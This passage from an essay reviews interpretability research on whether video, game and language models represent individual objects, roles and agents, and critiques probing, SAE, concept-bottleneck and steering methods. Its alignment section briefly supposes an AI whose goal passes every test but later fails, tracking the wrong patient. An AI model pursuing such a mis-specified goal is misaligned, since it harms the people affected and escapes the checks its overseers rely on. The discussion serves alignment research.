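Relying on some interpretability scores would lead to the same mistake. Dokme and Vishwanath used the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a feature's most activating clips are to one another. A category feature can score well because its clips resemble one another, but an index should score badly because it is reusable. A researcher who kept only high-scoring features might discard every index in the dictionary.

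The score also depends on which network measures the similarity. When Dokme and Vishwanath used each model's own activations, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36. When they used CLIP instead, both models' features scored about 0.68. CLIP was trained on captions, so it may be especially good at detecting similarities that captions mention, such as two objects being of the same kind, but it has no obvious way to detect that two different objects have the same role in their scenes.

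Automatic labels don't always favour category names, because they depend on what the describing model is instructed to report. Chiaburu and colleagues gave a captioning model one part of a picture at a time and instructed it to describe textures, shapes and colours. Most of the common words in the resulting explanations were generic. But this method would also miss an index, because a caption of one part of a still picture can't identify something as the same thing as before.

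The labels do contain information. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity fell from 0.35 to about −0.01. They also asked people to explain two features and predict their activity. People's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with only 14 images the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The two features were for branches and water, so the survey provides no evidence about how well people or language models would recognise an index.

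SAEs can also learn different dictionaries from the same activations. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several groups that found SAE features fragile or unstable. An index in one dictionary may be missing from another, so failing to find one in a single SAE is weak evidence that the network has none. Dokme and Vishwanath report that their scores varied by less than 1% over three training runs, but dictionaries with different features can have nearly equal scores. Spies and colleagues provide better evidence of stability, because a second SAE trained on Stan found the same kind of code for connections.

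Dokme and Vishwanath trained an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random, so that only the encoder could learn. Its features predicted actions with 19.6% accuracy, compared with 19.7% for a fully trained SAE. The trained directions did reconstruct the activations much better, with an R² of 0.910 compared with 0.578 after averaging over each clip. Action accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether the SAE has found the directions that the network uses.

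In another test, Gagvani and colleagues used SAE features to correct the driving model's choice of path, which reduced its error by 3.44%. An encoder that started from random weights and learned only this correction reduced the error by 2.86%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the SAE's features.

### A test for object features that don't depend on category

A fair test needs videos of two identical objects that move, cross paths and sometimes pass out of sight. Some videos should show cars, others mugs or dogs, and others shapes that belong to no familiar category. The researcher should know each object's true path but use it only to score the features.

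For a feature that is active on object A and not on its twin B at one moment, or active on both, the score could be

score = P(active on A later) − P(active on B later)

where P is the share of such cases. If the objects change places between the two moments, this separates the main possibilities. The table gives ideal values for two identical cars.

| What the feature encodes | Active on A later | Active on B later | Score |
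|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "Some object is here" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "Something on the left", where A started | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| An index attached to A | 100% | 0% | +1 |

Real features turn on and off between frames, so it makes sense to average each one over several frames. With thousands of features, a few will score well by luck, so the researcher should choose features using some of the car videos, then test them unchanged on new videos of cars, mugs and unfamiliar shapes. A feature that worked only for cars would fail, as would one that showed only that some object was present. The second kind would still count as a feature for objects in general if it was active on every kind of object and inactive on the background. It would also be worth repeating the search in several SAEs and in one trained on a network with random weights.

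The network might also spread its mark for an individual over many features, so that no single feature scores well. To check this, the researcher could train the same pairwise probe on the original activations, on the sparse codes, and on the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the probe could follow A through a crossing from the original activations but not from the sparse codes, the SAE would have lost information that the network had. If the probe also succeeded on the unreconstructed part, at least some of the lost information would be there. If it failed on all three, the network might not track individuals at all, and changing the SAE would be unlikely to help.

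The final step is to swap the index features of two identical cars in a video-prediction model. This should swap the cars' predicted futures, while swapping randomly chosen features of equal strength should not. If swapping the same index features between two footballs also swapped their predicted futures, those features would be marking individuals regardless of category.

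## Whether world models represent agents as agents

If a video model tracks two footballs as individuals, it can predict their paths from their speeds and from what hits them. Two cars are harder to predict, because one driver may brake for a child on the kerb whom the other driver can't see. A model could therefore gain from encoding that a car behaves like something with a driver. But a probe that picks out pedestrians and moving cars might have found any of these:

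- a kind that happens to be an agent, such as "pedestrian"
- something that moves by itself, meaning that it starts, stops or turns without a push
- something whose behaviour depends on its goals or perceptions

To represent a pedestrian as an agent, a model has to represent her goals or what she perceives. Only then could it predict that she will wait for a car she has seen but may step out in front of one that a parked bus hides from her. Recognizing that she is a pedestrian is not enough, since a photograph can show that, and neither is detecting that she moves by herself, since a clockwork toy does too.

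### What makes something an agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

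0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing right then gives

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

and choosing left gives 0.70. A real mouse that learned about the change over repeated trials would start choosing left, while a clockwork mouse built to go right would not. Until the ice changes, both mice always choose right, so no amount of video from before the change could tell them apart.

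This definition excludes some things that seem to have a purpose. A rock may happen to fit a pipe and block the water, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on and off as before. A policy that a network learned by trial and error usually doesn't adapt either once training stops. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat or the policy as an agent only together with the process that created it, since the designers or the training would have adapted.

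The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is looser than Kenton and colleagues' definition. It treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever that is the most effective way to predict it, so a video game character with fixed rules can count as an agent. This suits world models because they are trained to predict, and the thing on the screen doesn't need to have a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction about chatbots, which may behave in ways that lead people to describe them as having intentions without that behaviour being evidence that they do. Kenton and colleagues' definition is still useful for testing world models because it suggests an experiment: change what a thing's actions lead to and check whether the model predicts different behaviour.

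### The same shape with and without a goal

In the 1940s, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of geometric shapes moving around. As *fog* (2026) recounts, viewers described a story in which a bigger triangle bullies two smaller shapes. Nothing about a triangle's appearance or kind suggests a bully, so the viewers must have relied on how it moved.

Moving shapes therefore make a good test for a network, if the same shape sometimes behaves like an agent and sometimes doesn't. A researcher could make three clips of a grey disc. In the first, it rolls to a stop as if someone had pushed it. In the second, it chases another disc. In the third, it repeats its exact path from the chase, but the other disc follows an unrelated path. The table shows when each kind of readout should respond.

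| What the readout encodes | Rolling | Chasing | Chase path replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disc" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Moves by itself" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Is chasing the other disc" | No | Yes | No |

Nearness could be a problem here too, because a chaser tends to stay close to its target. The clips should therefore also match the distances between the discs. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) describes displays that allow fine control over how directly a "wolf" pursues a "sheep". At a setting of 90 degrees, the wolf may move at right angles to the line between them, but never away from the sheep.

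Even a readout that passed this test might respond to an iron ball rolling towards a magnet. To rule this out, the researcher could put a wall between the two discs, so that the chaser can't reach the target by moving straight ahead. A model that represents the chaser as an agent should predict that it will go around the wall, while a model that represents only attraction should predict that it will get stuck. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on the activations of a video world model, although suitable material exists. For example, *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) offers PHASE, a dataset of simple animations of social scenes.

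*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) comes close to such a test. It adapts an experiment by Amanda Woodward, who found in 1998 that infants attribute goals to people but not to inanimate objects. In the adapted version, an actor, either a girl or a suitcase, goes to one of two objects, and the objects then swap places. The girl follows the object to its new place, while the suitcase repeats its old path. A network has to predict whether the actor will go left or right.

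One network reached 100% accuracy, but it was given the relevant distinction because each actor was labelled "animate" or "inanimate". A network without these labels reached about 80% with 320 training examples and 87% with 1,280. However, the kind of actor always determined its behaviour, so either network could succeed by learning that girls follow objects and suitcases don't.

A later experiment is more informative, because the networks saw each new actor behave in one scene before predicting what it would do in another. The network without labels could have used that behaviour, but it scored only 65% on new actors, where guessing would score 50%. This would be a proper test if some suitcases followed the object and some girls repeated their old paths, since the kind of actor would no longer reveal the answer. Infants may be able to pass a similar test. Treger and Ullman cite a 2005 finding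 by Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon that infants attribute goals to unfamiliar objects that move by themselves.

### Other vehicles in driving models

Predicting what other road users will do is useful for driving. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied one model that imitates recorded driving, one that learned by trial and error in a simulator, and one that predicts the paths of several vehicles. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained linear probes to predict which square another vehicle would be in one to four seconds later.

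The probes did better on the models' activations than on the raw inputs, so the models had learned something useful about other vehicles, but not much. For the imitating model, the probes' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was below 10%. The improvement over the raw inputs was also smaller for vehicles that turned or reversed than for those that drove straight. A vehicle driving straight is the easiest to predict without reference to its driver's goals, because it will mostly keep moving the same way.

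The probe's signal for the area around the car became clearly stronger only in the last second before a collision, which is too late to avoid it. The two models that control a car also drove worse when all the other vehicles were removed, although an empty road should be easier. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the models rely partly on a spurious cue, the presence of other vehicles.

They then changed the encoded prediction for one vehicle and used another probe to read the car's own plan. Some edits made the other vehicle seem about to cross the car's path, and others corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating model, 37 of 58 for the model that learned by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for the model that predicts paths. This is good evidence that the plans depend on predictions about particular vehicles, though a comparison with equally large random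 edits would make it stronger. The car should also change its plan to avoid a rolling barrel, so the result doesn't show that the models represent other vehicles as agents.

The study doesn't control for the type of vehicle. It reports accuracy by "type", but this means the type of path, such as straight or turning. The inputs include each vehicle's length and width, so a model could learn that long vehicles turn slowly without representing anything about their drivers. The inputs also list each vehicle separately, unlike the single vector behind the driving SAE's features, so the models don't have to pick out individual vehicles.

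The inputs that the study lists for other vehicles include their goal positions, so a model that used these goals would not have had to infer them from behaviour. A researcher could easily test whether the model uses them by changing one car's goal, keeping its size, position and speed the same, and checking whether its predicted path bends towards the new goal. To test whether the model represents what drivers can see, they could place two identical cars at equal distances from a pedestrian and block one driver's view with a bus. If it does, it should predict that only the driver with a clear view will brake early.

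### The villager under the leaves

An agent's appearance can also lead a network to treat it as an object. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a network that plays Minecraft. VPT learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing and was then trained to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that starts with chopping down a tree. It outputs key presses and mouse movements rather than predictions of future frames, so it is a policy and not a world model in the usual engineering sense.

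The researchers first tried ordinary villages, where VPT sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves. Those villagers quickly ran away, and VPT stopped attacking them. The researchers then replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes, held still by invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which took about 20 punches.

A brown shape under leaves seems to have been enough to trigger chopping, even when the shape was a villager. VPT may still have encoded both "villager" and "looks like a trunk", with only the second affecting its actions. Its training also did little to make it treat villagers differently, since they don't help with making a pickaxe.

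The villagers who ran away are weak evidence that VPT distinguishes things that move by themselves, because running also took them out of reach and out from under the leaves. VPT may have stopped because they no longer looked like tree trunks. A better comparison would keep the villager under the leaves and vary only whether it moves, then do the same with a brown block. Jucys and colleagues describe their behavioural experiments as anecdotes, and they studied only one trained version of VPT.

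### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT

The clearest example of a model separating a role from appearance comes from the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but non-linear probes could recover the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to encode the board non-linearly.

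Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier researchers had looked for the wrong property. They trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means that an Othello disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely colour for each square and move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
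| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%. The linear probe for black and white may therefore have learned very little about colour.

A simple formula explains why. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc's colour is then

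colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. As with pairs of patches, a probe that only adds can't compute this product. A non-linear probe can, so it could recover colour even though the network encoded the role.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why it is more natural for the network to encode discs by role, as "mine" or "yours", than by color. The network predicts black's and white's moves in turn, and the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player making the move and which to the opponent. Encoding discs by role lets the network apply the same rule at every move.

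Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses this encoding to predict moves. They shifted its activations along the probe's directions to flip a disc between "yours" and "mine", then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

This result holds even when appearance and category stay the same. A paddle in Pong stays on its owner's side of the screen, but a black disc in Othello switches between "mine" and "yours" at every turn, even if it doesn't move or change colour, so the code can't be a code for colour or position.

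However, "mine" may mean only "belonging to the side that moves next". The games in the training data consisted of random legal moves, so the players had no goals. They would play the same way even if the rules changed so that the player with fewer discs won, which means they are not agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Othello-GPT represents a role that an agent could have, but there is no evidence that it represents an agent.

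In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and linear probes on a similar model. The probes became more accurate in deeper layers. The SAEs' features formed clearer patterns on the board. Edges and corners stood out in the first layer, and central squares stood out in later ones. Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs separate the model's features better than probes do.

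The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the SAE and probe maps measure different things. For SAEs, they counted how often each square appeared among the features that best predicted whether it was empty, the player's or the opponent's. For probes, they counted neurons whose weights pointed in a similar direction to the "mine" probe. They also didn't compare features for "mine" and "yours" with features for black and white, so their results don't show which distinction the SAE features fit better. Robert Aizi's earlier report, which they cite, is less encouraging. According to its title, SAEs found "only 9/180 board state features".

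Some SAE features seemed to track whether the opponent could still flip a disc, but they may not show that the model encodes strategy. The best example concerned a corner, where a disc can never be flipped, so the feature may only have detected that the corner was occupied. Du and colleagues accept that such features may just detect corners and edges. The features also varied between training runs.

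### People and their beliefs in language models

Language models learn from descriptions of people who do have goals, so representing agents should be more useful to them. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the parts of four models that distinguish animate from inanimate things. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which they expected to favour an inanimate cause.

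In each model, they found a set of connections that largely accounted for this preference, ranging from under 2% of all connections in Qwen 3 to about 13% in other models. Random sets of the same size had almost no effect. But they kept only the sentence pairs that a model already handled correctly, about half of the total, and the connections worked better on some related tasks than on others. The animate words were all nouns for people, so the models may have been matching a type of noun to the verb without representing anyone's goals. Michael Hanna and colleagues ran a closer equivalent to the moving shapes in 2023. They found, according to Punzo and colleagues, that language models adjust when a story makes a normally inanimate thing behave as if it were alive.

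Questions about belief can test whether a model represents agents apart from their category, because two characters may both be people and differ only in what they have seen. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang reported that linear probes could detect from a model's activations whether a character's belief was true or false. Editing the related activations changed the models' answers to questions about beliefs.

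This evidence calls for caution because Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that readouts of belief, though they improve with model size, are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a story could make GPT-3.5 fail. It could still answer that someone would believe a misleading label on a bag, for example, even when the bag was transparent. That model is old, but a probe could rely on the same kind of shortcut if certain phrases usually accompany false beliefs.

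In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues used stories in which two characters each change an object. Some of the stories specify whether one character can see what the other does. By copying activations between stories, the researchers found that the model links each character to an object and its state through codes for the order in which they appear in the story, much like binding IDs. Another code links a character to what they saw the other one do.

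This is the best evidence that a network can encode what an individual has perceived and use it to predict that individual's beliefs, because the category "person" alone can't determine the answer. But the stories state who can see whom. A video model would have to infer this from where people are looking and what blocks their view, and there seems to be no published test of whether any model does so when the people's appearance is held fixed.

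## What this means for explaining models by human concepts

Explanations of a network in human terms often list concepts with a score for each. For a street with two cars, the list might be "car: yes, red: yes, braking: yes". This doesn't specify which car is braking, which a driver following one of them needs to know. A better explanation would attach the property to a particular car, as in braking(car 2).

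### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier labels a picture "zebra". The researcher runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped group.

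The classifier's sensitivity to stripes on a picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

f(x) is the activation at that layer, and h turns it into a score for "zebra". If S is positive, moving the activation slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The concept's overall score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive S.

Even two random sets of pictures produce a boundary, and therefore a vector. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

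Even with this protection against meaningless vectors, a vector's name can be misleading. In one test, sorting pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO" put three pictures of pinstripes at the top. The vector had probably picked up the suits and ties in the pictures of CEOs. A vector for "braking" could encode brake lights or a queue of traffic. It would also give one number for the whole street, however many cars were in it.

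### Concept bottlenecks

A concept activation vector describes a network after training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead make the network use named concepts. One part, g, predicts the concepts from the input, and another part, f, predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

answer = f(g(x))

In one application, a function g scores a knee x-ray for ten features, such as bone spurs, and a second function, f, grades the arthritis from those scores. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that score, and f will recalculate the grade.

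The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% and the ordinary network 17.5%. The bottleneck model predicted the birds' attributes with an error of 3.1%, while linear probes on the ordinary network had an error of 9.3%.

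But the bird attributes describe species, not individual birds. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species. If most crows in the data have black wings, a white crow also gets the label "black wings". The x-ray labels, by contrast, can differ between patients with the same grade. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concepts in such models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so a high score for "black wings" may not come from the wings.

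### Two streets with the same concept scores

Suppose two streets each have one red car and one blue car. On street A, the red car is braking and the blue one is keeping its speed. On street B, it is the other way round.

| Concept | Street A | Street B |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | Yes |
| Red | Yes | Yes |
| Blue | Yes | Yes |
| Braking | Yes | Yes |
| Number of cars | 2 | 2 |
| Number of braking cars | 1 | 1 |

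If a bottleneck passes on only this list, the model has to give the same answer for both streets. When the two streets are equally common, its answer to whether the red car is braking will be right at most half the time.

Adding a concept for "red and braking" would separate these two streets, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten colours, ten kinds of vehicle and ten kinds of movement would need 1,000 combined concepts. If both cars were red, even those concepts couldn't show which one was braking, because "a red car is braking" would be true either way. The two cases differ only in which car the concept applies to, written as braking(car 1) or braking(car 2).

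Real scores are usually decimals, and small differences between them can carry extra information. If engineers train both parts of the bottleneck together, the network could learn to score "red" at 0.97 on street A and 0.93 on street B, and use the difference to answer correctly. Researchers call this leakage. The answer would then depend on information that the concept names don't describe.

A flat list of concepts can also miss information that the network has. Earlier research suggested that CLIP treats pictures and captions as unordered collections of concepts. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) limits this claim to comparisons between pictures and text. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that probes can recover objects from CLIP's embeddings of a single modality. However, CLIP combines concepts into objects differently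 from one combination to the next, so a simple network can't learn the rule. If a readout fails to link "red" and "braking" to the same car, it may therefore have missed information that the network has.

### Attaching concepts to objects

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) tries to close the gap by finding the objects before naming the concepts. A detector proposes boxes, and the method crops the picture to each one. A tool based on CLIP scores concepts for every crop and for the whole picture. The method then combines the scores and passes them to a linear classifier.

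The paper also introduces COCOLogic, a set of photographs whose classes follow logical rules about objects, such as "pair of pets". The table compares the method with an ordinary bottleneck and with one that has the same number of active concepts as the method but no objects. The COCOLogic and SUN397 scores are accuracies, and the others are average precision.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Equal number of concepts | With objects (Mask R-CNN) | With objects (SAM) |
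|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOLogic | 58.8 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
| PASCAL VOC | 82.4 | 82.9 | 85.8 | 84.4 |
| COCO, detailed categories | 59.2 | 61.7 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| COCO, broad categories | 84.7 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 86.9 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 |

Using objects helped on every dataset, and it helped most on COCOLogic. But Mask R-CNN had learned to detect the same COCO categories that define COCOLogic's classes. SAM, a general segmentation model, gives a fairer estimate of what objects add, and it scored only 2.4 points higher than the bottleneck with the same number of concepts.

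Higher accuracy also doesn't mean that the final classifier receives information about which concept belongs to which object. The method can combine the scores by adding them, taking the largest or counting them, all of which can lose that information. Listing each object's scores separately keeps it, but this generally did worse than adding or taking the largest.

Even the separate lists have a limit, because the classifier only adds up weighted scores. Write 1 or 0 for whether each of two cars is red and whether it is braking:

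| Car 1 red | Car 1 braking | Car 2 red | Car 2 braking | Is a red car braking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The two "yes" rows add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the two "no" rows, so no threshold can separate the "yes" rows from the "no" rows. The same was true of the pairwise probe that only adds. The classifier needs some way to check whether two properties belong to the same object.

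A logical rule can require that several concepts apply to the same object. Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, use slots to produce statements such as color(obj1, red), which they pass to a separate reasoning program. One of their rules checks whether a single object is large, red, metal and a cube. On rendered scenes, with labels for 15% of the training pictures, 93.8% of the predicted properties were correct, and a logic program that used them was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over five rules.

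However, ordinary Slot Attention with the same logic program scored 96.8%, even though only 70.8% of its predicted properties were correct. A system can evidently answer these questions well while getting many of the objects' properties wrong, so the accuracy of its answers is a poor check on its explanations.

The name "obj1" also applies only within one picture, so the same car could be "obj2" in the next frame. Statements that explain a prediction about a braking car would need to use the same name for the car over time, including while a bus hides it. A slot in a video model sometimes stays with one object in this way, but it can also switch to a similar-looking one.

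### Steering a judgement about physics

If a concept vector captures something a model uses, adding it to the activations should change the model's behaviour. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried this with the concept "physically impossible". Alam trained probes to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos using VideoMAE's activations, averaged over all patches. The best probe, at layer 5 of 12, was 70.1% accurate. Alam scaled its weights to length 1 to get the concept vector v, then added α times v to every patch's activation. The probe classified all 72 test videos as impossible at α = 5 and as possible at α = −5.

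This seems like strong control over the model, but the same layer-5 probe supplied the vector and measured its effect. If w is the probe's weights, adding αv to every patch at that layer raises its score by

w · αv = α‖w‖

As with the edits by Joseph and colleagues, the probe's output can therefore change even if the rest of the network never uses the direction. Steering also reduced the probe's accuracy to 50%, because half of the test videos were possible and half were impossible.

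Alam's main control was to add the vector at each layer in turn. This changed the probe's answers at layers 0 to 5 but not at layers 6 to 11, and Alam concludes that the relevant representation is at layer 5 or earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, and information flows only forwards through the network, so edits at later layers could not have affected it. The effect from earlier layers is a little more informative, since the change had to persist through the layers in between.

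Alam also found that the vector was at 90 degrees to a direction for left or right motion and at 85 degrees to one random direction. Alam takes the 85 degrees as a sign that the vector has meaningful structure. But two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions are usually within about 4 degrees of a right angle, so a single angle of 85 degrees is weak evidence of this. Steering the model with random vectors of the same length would have been a more useful control, but Alam reports no such test.

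The probe was also nearly as accurate at layer 0 (69.8%) as at layer 5, so it may have relied on simple visual differences. Joseph and colleagues found no reliable rise in accuracy in the middle layers of the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models. In the larger models that did show this rise, they needed about 20 directions to distinguish possible from impossible videos, while Alam found two or three.

A stronger test would measure the effect of steering with something other than the probe. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) measures surprise by V-JEPA's prediction error. Researchers could steer an early layer and check whether that error changes, though the error can also depend on the type of motion. Alam suggests decoding the edited activations into video so people could see whether anything in the scene had changed.

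The names of the vectors are uncertain too. IntPhys has three groups of videos, and Alam trained a separate vector for each. Alam calls the groups object permanence, continuity and solidity, while Joseph and colleagues call them object permanence, shape constancy and spatiotemporal continuity. The vectors would be the same under either set of names.

Each vector describes a whole video, whatever it is called. If one ball vanished while an identical ball kept rolling normally, adding the vector to every patch couldn't make the model treat only one of them as impossible.

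### Human concepts and AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. According to one argument, being able to read and edit an AI's whole world model would be enough for alignment, even if its plans and values stayed hidden. People care about things like a patient's health, but it is much easier to train an AI on measurements, such as a monitor reading. If researchers could find "this patient's health" in the world model, they could define a goal in terms of the patient and train a new agent to pursue it.

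The argument relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some ways of summarising the world are useful because of how the world is structured, so different learners should converge on them. The concept "tree" is a plausible example. Proponents also expect a world model to store its contents in consistent formats, because many parts of the AI have to read those contents. Decoding a format might then reveal many concepts at once.

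The evidence for consistent formats is mixed. Researchers used ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model described the tower as being in Rome, but didn't mention it when the conversation was about Rome. The edit had changed one way the model retrieved the fact without changing everything the model associated with the city.

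Critics object that an AI's concepts don't determine its motives, since it can know what a patient is without caring about patients. Proponents accept this and say they would use the concepts to build another agent with the right goal. That answers the objection to reading the world model, but they would still have to make the new agent pursue the goal.

A different objection is that a model's concepts may not match human ones. A world model can divide the same people by job, by nationality or in ways that have no name. Several of its concepts might roughly fit "patient", and choosing the wrong one could produce a goal that works in every test and fails later. The available concepts also depend on how the model was trained, so researchers may not be able to find good goals in every model.

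This mismatch is more likely for individuals than for kinds. Suppose a hospital robot has to give a drug to one of two patients in identical gowns. If its goal is defined only with the concept "patient", giving the drug to either one would be a success. People care which patient gets the drug, but a model may be able to predict video without keeping track of which is which, as with the two red cars. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore seems more plausible for kinds, because people often care about differences between individuals that don't help prediction.

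If ordinary training teaches world models to represent individuals separately from their categories, researchers could look for each patient's code in an existing model and attach a goal to it. They would still need to check that the code kept tracking the patient when a curtain hid them. They might also have to look for a relation between activations, since sparse features can miss individuals that the network encodes.

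If a model identifies individuals mostly by nearness, appearance and category, there is less hope of giving it goals in terms of human concepts. A goal such as "don't hit pedestrians" might still work, because it applies to every pedestrian. But a goal about one patient could transfer to someone who looked similar or took the same bed. This failure would be hard to notice in tests with only one patient.

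If the separation has to be built in, engineers could give the world model a record for each person and let the agent learn about the world only through those records. Some alignment researchers already favour building a world model that people can understand and restricting the agent to it. This design would make it clearer where to attach a goal, but it wouldn't help much with existing models that lack such records. Each record would also have to stay matched to the right person.

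### Reporting a concept

A researcher who reports a concept should say whether it is a kind, a role or an individual, and name the control that supports that classification. A role, such as "mine" or "yours" in Othello, can apply to different individuals at different times.

| Claim | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | "Car" | The readout works on unfamiliar cars and rejects other objects of similar colour, size and position |
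| Role | "The car in front" | The readout switches when two cars change places, although neither changes in appearance |
| Individual | "Car 2" | The readout follows one of two identical cars after they have crossed out of sight |

A researcher who claims that a model represents a property such as "braking" should also say which object has that property. If they averaged the activations over the whole picture, they can claim only that "something here is braking". To claim braking(car 2), they should show that the readout changes when car 2 brakes and stays the same when an identical car beside it brakes.

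The report should also describe the examples used to name the concept, including what else they had in common. If the only clips of braking cars came from traffic jams, the name "braking" is a guess, and "braking or in a traffic jam" is more accurate.

A researcher who edits a model's activations along a direction found by a probe should measure the effect with something other than that probe, and compare it with the effect of random edits of the same size. They should also report what happened to objects the edit wasn't aimed at. If an edit aimed at one car makes two cars brake, it may have changed a concept the model uses, but it doesn't support a claim about how the model represents either car individually.

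When a control is missing, the claim should be narrower. For example, "the model tracks the red car" might become "a probe finds red and car at the right place while the car is in view". An engineer reading the narrower claim would know not to rely on the model to track the car once it goes behind a bus.
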